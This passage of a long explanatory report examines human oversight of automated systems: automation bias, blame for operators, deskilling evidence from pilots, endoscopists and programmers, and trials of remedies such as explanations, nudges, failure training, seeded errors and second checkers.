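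The incident was one of a series, and the agent's answer cannot explain them all. Waymo had already recalled its software in December 2025 over similar incidents. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the company attributed them to an August change in how the software predicted the behavior of other road users. After a car stopped for a school bus, the software could wrongly classify the car as blocking the bus and make it drive on to clear the road. This explanation did not involve a remote agent. Waymo said that it had corrected the fault in every affected car by 17 November, two months before the Austin incident.

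The violations continued. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a *recall query*, an investigation into whether a recall worked, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened it because most of the incidents it had counted happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. NHTSA has not yet established the cause of those later incidents, which could be the software, wrong answers by agents or both. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that Waymo said it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

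### Who takes the blame

After the crash in Tempe, prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber with a crime. They did charge the operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, had described this kind of outcome in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. In a *moral crumple zone*, a person takes the blame for the failure of a system she had only limited control over, which protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it. Elish's examples included the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France 447. In both, she argued, public accounts focused on the operators' errors and gave too little weight to the system that had shaped them.

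Her argument is a serious objection to calling operators the weakest link. The operator is usually the last person who could have prevented an accident, so the operator's mistake is the easiest to see. The company may have decided months earlier to remove a second operator or disable an emergency brake, but that decision is harder to notice because it caused no immediate harm. A company that describes its operators as the weak point may also find it easier to dismiss one than to redesign the system.

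The British Post Office scandal is a more extreme case than Tempe. A faulty accounting system showed shortfalls that did not exist, and 736 people who ran local post offices were wrongly prosecuted as a result. CSET treats this as automation bias, because people believed the system despite substantial evidence that it was wrong. Those who pursued the cases relied too heavily on the system, but the people punished had only used it.

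The concept fits the Tempe crash less well. Uber's operator worked under bad arrangements, but she controlled whether she looked at her phone, and the NTSB thought that watching the road would probably have been enough. The operator also doesn't always end up with the blame. The Florida jury assigned a third of the blame to Tesla, and CSET observes that people often blame the software when automated cars crash.

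### What hindsight does to the evidence

Investigators know how an accident ended, which can make an operator's mistake look more obvious than it was. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this effect in 1975 by asking people to judge how likely various outcomes of a historical event had been. Those he told the real outcome rated it as more likely than those he did not tell, and were largely unaware that knowing it had influenced them.

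Hindsight probably distorts judgements of the Patriot crew most. We now know that the "missile" was a Tornado, so firing looks reckless. If it had been a missile and the crew had waited, an inquiry might have criticised them for ignoring a clear warning from a system designed to provide it. A fair assessment depends on what a competent crew would have done with the same information on screen and the same minute to decide.

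Hindsight is a weaker objection to NHTSA's findings on Tesla. Investigators measured how long hazards were visible, and knowing about the crash doesn't change that measurement. Hindsight does affect their conclusion that an attentive driver would have avoided the crash. In Volvo's experiments, some drivers who were looking at the road still hit an obstacle because they expected the car to deal with it. Some of the Tesla drivers may have been watching too, in which case telling them to pay attention would not have been enough.

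### The accidents that operators prevent

Accident reports make operators look worse than they are, because the machine errors that operators catch are usually not investigated. A rare exception is a 737 Max flight the day before the first crash. A different crew was flying the same aircraft when MCAS began pushing the nose down. They switched off the motor MCAS was using, flew the rest of the way without it and landed safely. Investigators studied that flight in detail only because the aircraft crashed the next day.

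Senator Edward Markey asked Waymo and six other companies how often their remote agents intervene, and all of them refused to say, according to School Bus Fleet. Without that number, outsiders who know only about the violations cannot work out how often the agents are wrong. Suppose that Waymo's agents gave ten wrong answers about school buses, each leading to a violation. The agents would have been right 99.9% of the time if the cars had asked 10,000 times, but only half the time if the cars had asked 20 times.

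Unrecorded successes are a reason to doubt the weakest-link claim, but they are not evidence against it. Operators may catch most errors and still miss enough that better checking would be the most useful improvement. They may also catch very few, so that safety depends almost entirely on the machine's accuracy. Anthropic's test with planted commands suggests this can happen.

### A weak point without a culprit

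The usual reply to Elish is that identifying a weak point need not mean blaming anyone. An engineer who finds that a bridge will fail first at a certain bolt might strengthen the bolt, reduce the load on it or add a second one. Likewise, finding that a system is most likely to fail at the operator's check could be a reason to give the operator more time, a better display or a colleague.

The NTSB's purpose is to prevent accidents, and American law bars the use of its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. After the Tempe crash, it named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. But it assumed that some operators would be inattentive, and it directed its recommendations at organisations. It asked Uber to finish setting up a safety management system, and asked Arizona to make companies that test self-driving cars explain how they would deal with inattentive operators.

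Investigators can name an operator's error as a cause without assigning blame, but an operator, unlike a failed part, can be punished for it. Prosecutors, employers and journalists also read accident reports, and they are not bound by the NTSB's purpose of preventing accidents. Operators who expect punishment have less reason to report the mistakes they catch or almost fail to catch, and pilots' voluntary reports are among the few records of such events. Blame can therefore make a system less safe even when the operator was careless.

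## Whether people lose the skill they need to check

An operator who watches closely can still miss an error if she no longer knows what a right answer looks like. Her catch rate, c, depends on the chance that she examines a wrong output properly, a, and the chance that she then recognises and corrects the error, s:

c = as

Suppose the hospital doctor examines 80% of the old program's wrong suggestions and corrects 75% of those she examines, for a catch rate of 60%. If years of accepting the program's doses reduce the share she corrects from 75% to 50%, her catch rate falls to 40%, and she lets through 300 errors in 10,000 cases instead of 200. Her attention has not changed, so reminding her to be careful would do little good.

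*Deskilling* is the loss of the ability to do a task unaided after doing it with a machine. Bainbridge expected it in operators who only watched a process, and she also worried that later generations would never have run one by hand. People who have lost a skill may recover it with practice, but those who never had it must learn it from the beginning and may not know they lack it.

A low catch rate alone does not show that either has happened. Sánchez describes an experiment in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without an AI's prompts. Where the AI missed a cancer, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. They evidently had the skill to find many of these cancers but did not use it when the AI was there. To measure skill, researchers have to test people without the AI. *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), a study of AI in cancer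 diagnosis, also distinguishes how well people perform with AI from how well they perform without it afterwards.

Even how well people perform without the system is only a rough guide to how well they can check its output. The doctor could forget how to calculate a dose and still notice the word "allergy" in a letter.

### Pilots who could fly but lost their place

In 1971 Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained people to fly by instruments, then tested them after four months without flying. Their hand-eye skills lasted well, but their mental skills, such as remembering procedures and picturing the aircraft's position, deteriorated significantly. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) looked for the same pattern in airline pilots who flew constantly but left much of the work to computers. They put 16 of these pilots, with nearly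 18,000 flying hours each on average, in a Boeing 747 simulator and took away parts of the automation.

The pilots mostly flew well by hand, although only two said they ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director (a display that tells the pilot how to steer) turned off. With both off, the pilots missed 7 of 48 assigned speeds by more than 10 knots on arrival at the airport, compared with 4 of 48 on autopilot, a difference that chance could explain. They had more trouble when they had to abandon a landing and climb away, which leaves less time to think.

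Navigation went much worse. A computer normally tracks the aircraft's position and moves on to each stage of the route, but here the pilots had to do both using radio beacons. All but one tuned the equipment correctly, so they had not forgotten how it worked. But seven misjudged the point at which to abandon the landing, three descended below the minimum altitude, and six flew the wrong heading afterwards. Only one pilot made no errors. The others had typically failed to consult the chart, work out where they were and decide what came next.

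Casner and colleagues also seeded three instrument faults, after secretly disabling the system that warns of them:

| Pilots, out of 16, who | Slow altimeter | Wrong heading | False airspeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remarked that something was wrong | 16 | 15 | 16 |
| Checked other instruments | 11 | 10 | 15 |
| Diagnosed the fault | 13 | 9 | 15 |
| Left their altitude or heading, or came close to a stall | 12 | 6 | 15 |

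Nearly all the pilots noticed a problem, but many could not keep it from affecting the flight. All five pilots who did not check the other altimeters strayed from their altitude, as did seven of the 11 who did check them. When a false airspeed affected every speed display in the cockpit, half the pilots set off the stall warning at least four times.

To supervise an automated system and catch its mistakes, a pilot has to know where the aircraft should be and which indication to believe, and those were the skills that proved weakest.

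It is less certain that the pilots had *lost* these skills. Casner and colleagues tested them once, with no record of their earlier performance and no comparison group of pilots who had flown without automation. All 16 said they had trained thoroughly in radio navigation, so it is more likely that they lost that skill than that they never had it. It is harder to tell whether they lost the skill of handling instrument faults. Three pilots did not report considerable early training in dealing with puzzling readings, and those who practised this at their airlines did no better than the rest, so some may never have been good at it.

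The researchers also asked the pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56), and Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots keep their mental skills only if they follow along while the computer navigates. But the thoughts and the errors were recorded during the same few hours in the simulator, so a pilot who was inattentive that day would have produced both.

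### Endoscopists before and after AI

A study from Poland did have a baseline. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The *adenoma detection rate* is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one, and doctors with higher rates tend to prevent more cancers. AI can help by marking suspected growths on the screen.

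Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021 as part of a trial. After that, the AI switched on or off automatically depending on the date. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

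Their detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 patients) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex. The number of advanced adenomas (the kind most likely to become cancer) found per patient did not change.

The main weakness is that the centres became busier halfway through the study. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to take more patients off their waiting lists. They did 795 eligible colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI. The new patients may have been less likely to have adenomas, and busier doctors may have looked less carefully. The researchers had no record of how long each inspection took, and they did not know why 37% of the patients had come.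 Every centre in the study received the AI, so the study could not measure how much detection fell for these other reasons.

The results are mixed evidence that the doctors lost skill. Detection fell at all four centres, and only four endoscopists improved. But it fell most at the centres that had started highest, as would happen if their early figures had been partly luck. It fell by 15 points among the five women endoscopists and by only 3 among the 14 men, a change that chance could explain. In the second period, doctors using AI had a detection rate of 25.3%, no better than doctors had achieved without it a few months before. Across 20 randomised trials, AI raised detection by about eight points, so the low figure may mean that the patients had changed, or that the doctors were searching so much less that the AI could not make up for it.

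In Science Media Centre's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned against concluding that AI alone had caused the fall.

Even if AI did cause the decline, "deskilling" may be the wrong word. Budzyń and colleagues discount other influences over time, arguing that doctors this experienced are unlikely to change much in skill over a few months. The same argument makes it unlikely that the doctors forgot how to recognise an adenoma. The researchers suggest that people who get used to the AI become less motivated and less focused without it. In the formula above, that would be a fall in a rather than s, and it might reverse much faster than a loss of skill.

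If the effect is real, trials that support AI could also overstate its benefit when they compare AI-assisted colonoscopies with unaided ones by the same doctors. Working with AI on some days may have made those doctors worse on days without it.

### A contrary result from Norway

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. Mori also worked on the Polish study. The Norwegian study measured the share of patients with at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, so its percentages cannot be compared with the Polish ones.

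| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group was significantly worse after the AI was removed. The inexperienced group found more polyps while they had it, but almost all of that gain disappeared after adjustment for differences between patients.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it, so the harm may be temporary. Another possibility is that the experienced Norwegians were at little risk of losing skill. The AI did not improve their detection, perhaps because they paid it little attention, and if so, they would have kept practising the task themselves.

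The Norwegian study was also too small to rule out a loss. The confidence interval for the experienced group is compatible with a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in Poland. The study also excluded polyps under 5 mm, which a less careful search might miss first. Among the inexperienced doctors, ordinary learning over about a year and a half could have hidden some harm, and three of the seven did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

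According to Pedersen and colleagues, a three-year study by Okumura and others likewise found that detection without AI did not decline after AI was introduced, though doctors might have improved for other reasons over so long a period. The colonoscopy evidence therefore does not settle whether AI erodes skill at all. In a reply to letters about their study, the Polish researchers called it hypothesis-generating.

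### Programmers who never learned

A machine can stop beginners from gaining a skill in the first place. Shen and Tamkin (2026, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*) tested this in a randomised experiment with 52 mostly junior software engineers. All knew the programming language Python, but none knew Trio, a library of ready-made code for running several operations at once. They built two features with Trio, either by hand or with an AI assistant that could write the correct code on request, and then took a quiz on the library.

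*How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026), Anthropic's account of a study, reports that engineers who used AI averaged 50% on a quiz, while those who didn't averaged 67%. The AI group finished the coding task about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be chance. The gap in scores was widest on questions about finding and explaining errors in code, the skill that a reviewer of AI-written code needs most. Engineers without the AI had run into more errors and had to fix them, and the researchers think this is how those engineers learned.

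How people used the assistant seemed to matter. Twelve participants who relied on it heavily to write or debug their code averaged less than 40% on the quiz. Twelve others who asked it for explanations or about concepts averaged 65% or more, about the same as people who had coded by hand. But participants chose their own approach, so the ones who asked about concepts may have been better programmers, or more interested, from the start.

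Because participants were randomly assigned, this is the best evidence of the three that AI caused the difference. But the quiz came minutes after the task, and nobody knows whether the gap would have closed after a month of using Trio at work. The experiment also did not compare the AI with a helpful colleague, who might have kept beginners from making the same mistakes they would have learned from.

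Some other beginners may have learned more with AI. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that endoscopists who had trained with AI later did better colonoscopies than those who had trained without it, but they studied only six doctors. If the benefit is real, one plausible explanation is that this kind of AI marks a spot on the screen that the trainee still has to examine, whereas a programmer can add finished code to a program without reading it.

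### What a convincing study would need

Before-and-after comparisons such as the Polish one can show that unaided performance changed at real workplaces, but not why it changed. Short experiments can show that a machine caused a difference, but they end too soon to show whether it lasts. Comparing the work people do with AI to their exam results without it provides even weaker evidence. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports a pilot in which students scored much higher on assignments, where they could use AI, than in supervised exams, where they couldn't. The paper does not attribute the gap to AI, because assignments and exams also differ in format, stakes and timing.

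A convincing study would test operators working without the automated system, randomly assign some hospitals or airlines to use it and others not to, and repeat the test for several years. Suppose detection fell from 28% to 22% in hospitals with AI and from 28% to 25% in hospitals without it. Only three of the six percentage points could be due to the AI. The study would need many operators, because even thousands of colonoscopies by 13 doctors are evidence about only 13 people. It would have to track newcomers and veterans separately. It would also have to record where and how long people looked, to distinguish lost skill from reduced effort. Retesting operators after some weeks without the system would show whether the loss reversed.

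It should also include deliberately planted errors while the machine is on. Oversight depends on how many of an AI's mistakes people catch, but none of these studies measured that before and after long use. A doctor might become worse at finding adenomas alone and still be able to reject a false one that the AI marked.

Such a study would be difficult to run. Few hospitals would agree to go without a useful machine for years, and its makers would probably replace it before the results came in.

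### When the loss would not matter

Losing a skill is harmless if the person never has to check the machine or take over from it. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) prefer the term "skill reallocation" in a letter with the same title as the Polish study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. When a tool reliably takes over part of a task, doctors practise that part less and can give more attention to the rest. Van de Sande and colleagues consider this unsafe only if institutions fail to preserve the abilities people need when the machine is unavailable or misleading.

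Some machines already nearly meet this condition. Sánchez describes an AI that screens people with diabetes for eye disease without a specialist also reading the images. In a trial with 900 patients, it detected 87% of those with the disease and correctly cleared 91% of those without it. The staff who operate it don't need to know how to read the images, because nobody relies on them to overrule it.

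The prescribing program does not meet the condition as long as the doctor has to sign off on the dose. She can safely forget how to calculate doses if a pharmacist or a second program checks them, and if the hospital can wait when the system goes down. If her signature is the only check, the hospital is relying on a skill that it has given her no reason to practise. Even when a machine no longer needs an operator to check each answer, somebody must still be able to tell whether its answers are right. Researchers in the eye-screening trial could count the AI's errors only because they had correct diagnoses to compare its answers with.

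## Trials of ways to reduce overreliance

A hospital could end overreliance on its prescribing program by switching it off, but Skitka's simulated flights suggest that staff might then make more errors overall. Students with an automated aid responded correctly to 88.7 of 100 events on average, and students without it to 83.7. The poorer performance that Aviation Today reported among aided students was confined to the 12 events where the aid gave a wrong instruction or failed to announce a problem. The aided students responded correctly to fewer than six of these on average, and the unaided students to nearly all 12. On the other 88 events, the aided students gave 83 correct responses and the unaided students 72.

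Milder remedies can have the same drawback, because an operator who becomes more suspicious may reject good advice as well as bad. By the formula for joint errors, a remedy that raises the catch rate by Δc and the wrong-override rate by Δw reduces total errors only if

mΔc > (1−m)Δw

where m is the machine's error rate. If a program errs in 2% of cases, one extra percentage point of wrong overrides cancels out 49 extra points of catch rate. A trial that counts only catches can therefore make a harmful remedy look successful.

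### Explanations and warnings

Designers hope that an AI's explanation will expose bad reasoning, so that the operator rejects the wrong answers and keeps the right ones. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) tested this on online workers in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*. The workers judged whether reviews of beers and books were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. The AI was about as accurate as the workers, so they could not do well by copying it. Some saw its answer and confidence, while others also saw an explanation, such as the words in the review that most influenced it.

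On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time, and the AI was right 84% of the time. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence were right 89% of the time, and with an explanation added, they were right 88% of the time. Explanations did not significantly improve overall accuracy in any of the three tasks. With beer reviews and logic questions, they raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, so the effects nearly cancelled out. For the logic questions, the researchers wrote arguments supporting whichever answer the AI gave, even when it was wrong, and a good argument for a wrong answer can easily persuade people.

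The book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about one, explaining its answer raised accuracy by about five points. Most people could see these mistakes for themselves, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants learned from them to rely less on the AI.

They also tried explaining the second-best answer whenever the AI was unsure. People then agreed with the AI less often in those cases, as intended, but their accuracy did not significantly improve. Doubting the AI helped only if people also found the right answer themselves.

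Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argued that such explanations fail because reading them takes about as much effort as doing the task. They reasoned that an explanation should help if it makes checking much easier. They asked people to find the exit from a maze with an AI that was right 80% of the time. For some participants, a highlighted line showed the AI's route, which went through a wall when the AI was wrong.

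The line made no notable difference in small and medium mazes. In the largest, 50 squares by 50, people who saw the line accepted fewer wrong answers. Their overall accuracy also rose, so rejecting good advice does not seem to have offset this gain, though the researchers had not planned the accuracy analysis in advance. In further experiments, explanations reduced overreliance more when they were easier to check. For example, a highlighted line is easier to follow than a list of directions such as "left, up, right".

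The maze is a favourable case, because the line showed exactly how the AI had gone wrong. In some versions, the line even changed colour after it crossed a wall. A real system that could detect its own errors that reliably would not need a person to find them. The general point still applies to the hospital. A list of the documents the program could not read would direct the doctor to the letter, whereas a paragraph justifying penicillin would take her time to read and might persuade her.

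Explanations of medical images are usually harder to check. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested image-based explanations on clinicians judging written cases. Diagnostic accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points with a standard model and its explanations, but deliberately biased models seriously reduced it. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations showed that the biased models were using irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, but seeing this did not help clinicians do better. To benefit, they would have had to recognise the highlighted area as bone, realise that it was irrelevant to the diagnosis and then make the diagnosis themselves.

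The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a similar lack of benefit from explanations among 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with AI predictions, and 88.5% with both predictions and explanations. The last increase could be due to chance or to the neurosurgeons seeing the same scans again.

A warning that a particular answer may be wrong gives the operator something more definite to act on. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* gave 72 doctors with AI training six written cases and recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained serious planted errors. Half the doctors also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a standard test, plus an accuracy rating and a traffic light for each case. The researchers averaged the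 ratings from three language models of different families.

Doctors with these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the whole improvement came from the three flawed cases, the gain on each was about 15 points. That would be a substantial benefit, though the wide interval also allows for a small one. The average over all six cases can't show whether a yellow or red light led any doctor to reject a correct recommendation.

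Qazi and colleagues call the cues a behavioural nudge, but the traffic light also gave doctors new information from three other models' assessments of the answer. This information could have helped doctors without making them think harder. Its value in a hospital would depend on whether the other models could detect ChatGPT's natural mistakes as well as the planted ones. Models trained on similar material may make the same mistakes, and the light would then be green for a wrong answer.

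### Deciding before seeing the advice

Another approach is to make people think before the machine's answer can influence them. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared three ways of doing this. Online workers looked at photographs of meals and chose an ingredient to replace so that the meal would contain fewer carbohydrates. Some answered first and could revise their answer after seeing the AI's advice, some waited 30 seconds for the advice, and some saw it only if they asked. Others saw the advice and an explanation immediately, or had no AI. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions.

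The table shows how often people identified the right ingredient. The researchers reported the first and last columns, and the middle column is an approximation calculated from them.

| | AI wrong | AI right | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | 40% | 42% |
| Advice shown immediately | 8% | 72% | 56% |
| Own answer first, a wait or a request | 27% | 67% | 57% |

The three methods raised the catch rate from 8% to 27%. They did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer an initial answer over a simple wait. With all three, people were still far less accurate on these questions than people who had never seen the advice.

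Overall accuracy hardly changed, so the extra AI errors that people caught must have been offset by more mistakes on questions the AI got right. The rate of wrong overrides apparently rose from 28% to 33%. Vasconcelos and colleagues likewise say the methods reduced reliance on correct predictions as well as incorrect ones.

The methods helped people catch 19 percentage points more of the AI's errors, but also led them to override five points more of its correct answers. At those rates, the methods would reduce total errors only if the AI were wrong more than about 21% of the time. If they had the same effects on the doctor and the prescribing program erred in 2% of cases, then in 10,000 cases she would catch 38 more errors and introduce 490 new ones. The five-point figure is a rough estimate that could be partly due to chance, and a doctor would probably not reject a very accurate program's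 advice so readily. But a hospital should measure how often its doctors catch errors and how often they override correct advice before it copies the design.

Participants in this experiment only mildly disliked being slowed down, which is the best-known objection to such designs. They rated the slower designs as more complex (2.95 out of 5, against 2.64), but the differences in trust and in how much they wanted to use the system could be due to chance. A 30-second wait would also take up an eighth of a four-minute appointment. People who liked and trusted the system more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong, so a hospital that bought the program its doctors rated highest could get the one they checked least.

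The benefits were also uneven. On the full task, which included choosing a replacement ingredient, only people who said they enjoyed mental effort did significantly better when the AI was wrong. They went from 2% to 11%, while the others went from 3% to 6%.

A machine can also help people think without giving them an answer. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) summarises his own research comparing systems that gave direct answers with systems that supported deliberation. Direct answers were associated with greater reliance over time, and people who had come to rely on the system were then worse at detecting even obvious errors. He gives no figures there, so it is hard to weigh this harm against the time that direct answers save. If he is right, a short trial would favour direct answers, because they save time immediately and the missed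 errors come later.

### Letting trainees see the machine fail

The Volvo drivers who had a lesson on their car's limits hit the obstacle about as often as those who read a manual. Experiencing a failure may reduce overreliance more than hearing about one. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) tested this on engineering students who supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid announced faults, diagnosed them and recommended repairs. The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail. For half of them, it failed to announce two of ten faults during training.

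The students then worked with the aid for 100 minutes. It handled nine faults correctly and failed to announce the tenth.

| | Warned only | Had seen missed faults |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooked the first unannounced fault | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second unannounced fault | 22% | 18% |

Only about ten students in each group contributed to these figures, but the difference on the first fault is large enough that it is unlikely to be due to chance. The difference had disappeared by the second fault, because the students who had only been warned had now seen the aid fail too. The other group had already seen it fail during training, where its failures could do no harm.

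In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey similarly found that failures affected people's behaviour more than good performance did. This is encouraging for trainers, who can include only a few failures in a course. But participants in the spacecraft experiment were tested straight after training, and a doctor might forget the lesson after a year of good suggestions.

The training also did little to protect students against other kinds of failure. At the end of the session, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, and 74% of the students followed it, with almost no difference between the groups. In an earlier experiment, students who had seen wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not monitor the system more closely when the aid was silent. The hospital would therefore have to show its doctors both wrong suggestions and missing allergy warnings.

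A fifth of the students who followed the wrong diagnosis did so even though they had looked at all the information they needed to reject it. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. This is too pessimistic if it means that training never helps, but it is a good reason not to rely on training alone.

A drawback of the training was extra monitoring. When no fault was showing, the students who had seen failures requested about a third more readings per minute than the others. The experiment did not measure how often they rejected a correct diagnosis, so it can't rule out an increase in wrong overrides.

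Regular practice without the machine is meant to preserve the skill needed to check its output. The argument for it is based mostly on the mixed evidence about skill loss, and practising on real patients could harm them. Suppose the doctor errs in 10% of cases when working alone and in 2.58% with the new program. If she worked alone on one case in 20, she would make about 37 extra errors in 10,000 cases. She could avoid most of that harm by practising on old cases, or by choosing a drug herself before looking at the program's suggestion. The second method would let her practise during ordinary work and give her an answer of her own to compare with the program's.

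### Holding the operator accountable

Accountability gives the operator more reason to catch errors, because she bears more of the loss when one goes through. Payment has a similar effect. Vasconcelos and colleagues found that people overrelied less when they were paid more for a right answer.

In 2000 Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported that students made fewer omission and commission errors when they were accountable for their accuracy or overall performance. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance* tested 52 students on a simulated combat task with an aid that was right 60% or 80% of the time. The students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, unless the researchers had made them accountable.

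Imposing accountability made no significant difference to the pilots whom Mosier and colleagues tested, perhaps because they were already responsible for their passengers' lives and their own. Students in a laboratory, by contrast, have little at stake until somebody asks them to justify their work. Imposing accountability on doctors may also make no significant difference, for the same reason as with pilots.

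Operators' use of a system's suggestions also depends on which errors they are held accountable for. If the hospital investigates only the bad suggestions that an operator approved, she can protect herself by overriding anything doubtful. Her catch rate will rise, but so will her wrong-override rate, which nobody is investigating. Judging her on the accuracy of her final decisions would avoid that incentive, but the hospital would have to find out which decisions were right.

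### Planting errors at work

Airport security services face this problem with staff who search X-rays of baggage for weapons. Real weapons are rare, and when a screener misses one, usually nobody finds out. The services therefore use software to insert images of weapons into X-rays of real bags, and the screener learns at once whether she found the fake. This is only indirect evidence about overreliance, because screeners search for threats themselves rather than check a machine's answer. But the same method could give regular examples and feedback to operators who rarely see a machine fail, and help their employers estimate how often they catch its errors.

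The estimate needs many seeded errors to be useful. If the doctor caught 30 out of 100, her true catch rate for errors of that kind could plausibly be from 22% to 40%. Anthropic's planted commands show what such a test can reveal, but each tester saw only one, so the results are weak evidence of whether repeated seeding makes people better at checking.

Seeding should change behaviour partly by making errors seem more common. Take the ideal operator described earlier, who adjusts her threshold to the error rate she meets. If 2% of outputs are wrong, adding 316 seeded errors to 10,000 real cases raises the rate she sees to 5%. Her results on the real cases would then be:

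| | Real errors caught, out of 200 | Correct outputs spoiled |
|---|---|---|
| Without seeded errors | 34 | 16 |
| With seeded errors | 64 | 66 |

She catches nearly twice as many real errors, but total errors rise because her original threshold already minimised them. On these figures, seeding is worthwhile if a missed error does more than about 1.7 times as much harm as a spoiled output. That seems likely when the error is giving penicillin to an allergic patient, and less likely when the choice is between two similar antibiotics. The calculation assumes that she examines every output with equal care. If she had stopped looking, seeding might also help by giving her a reason to start again.

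Planting errors also means that the doctor has to spend time on 316 imaginary problems, and the hospital must be certain of stopping every planted prescription before it reaches the pharmacy. The planted errors have to resemble the ones the program makes on its own. If they are all obvious overdoses, the doctor may become very good at spotting overdoses and still not open the letter.

### Dividing the cases

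An organisation can decide which cases need a person at all, instead of trying to improve the operator's checking. Agarwal and colleagues used their results with radiologists to work out how best to assign cases. Unless the radiologists could learn to combine the evidence properly, it was usually best to give a case either to a radiologist or to the AI, and rarely to a radiologist with the AI's help. When the AI was uncertain, radiologists could do better without seeing its prediction.

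Suppose that 500 of the hospital's 10,000 patients have scanned letters that the program can't read. It makes 120 of its 200 errors on those patients and 80 on the other 9,500. The hospital lets the program decide for the 9,500 and gives the 500 to the doctor, who reads the letters and chooses the wrong drug for 50 patients (10%). The total is 80 + 50 = 130 errors, compared with 200 for the program alone and 258 when the inattentive doctor reviewed everything. She also has far fewer patients to consider and could spend more time on each.

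The saving depends on knowing in advance where the program is weak. A scanned letter is easy to identify, but in other settings the usual guide is the machine's confidence, which doesn't help with errors it makes confidently. Nobody would check the 80 remaining errors in the example, so a fault that suddenly affected ordinary patients could go unnoticed for a long time. To catch such faults, the hospital could have the doctor review a random sample of the 9,500. Without review, there would be no wrong overrides among them.

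A less drastic division of work, like the one in the Swedish MASAI trial, would keep a human reader on every case and add a second reader only for the riskiest cases.

### Adding a second checker

A second reader can add errors as well as remove them. In the hospital with the new program and the inattentive doctor, 258 of 10,000 prescriptions are wrong after the doctor's review. A pharmacist who caught 60% of those errors but introduced errors into 1% of the correct prescriptions would reduce the total to about 201. If she caught only 20%, perhaps because the doctor's signature reassured her, the total would rise to about 304. Crews of two in Skitka's experiments were as prone to automation bias as people working alone, and more than one lawyer missed the false citations in *Johnson v. Dunn*. The second reader should therefore form her own view before she sees the first reader's.

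A second AI costs less than a human checker and doesn't get tired, and Anthropic's automated check caught far more of the planted commands than people did. But a language model can also rely too much on another machine. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) tested this with 11 configurations of language models, which looked for security flaws in computer code. The models also received notes from a conventional code-analysis program. Some of the notes were false, either listing a missing safety check as present or an existing one as missing.

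False assurances reduced detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points compared with true notes about the same operations. False alarms never significantly reduced accuracy. After an alarm, the models often looked for the safety check and found it, but they tended to accept an assurance without looking. This resembles the omission errors of people who assume nothing is wrong because an alarm is silent. The paper has not been peer-reviewed and covers only single functions in two programming languages.

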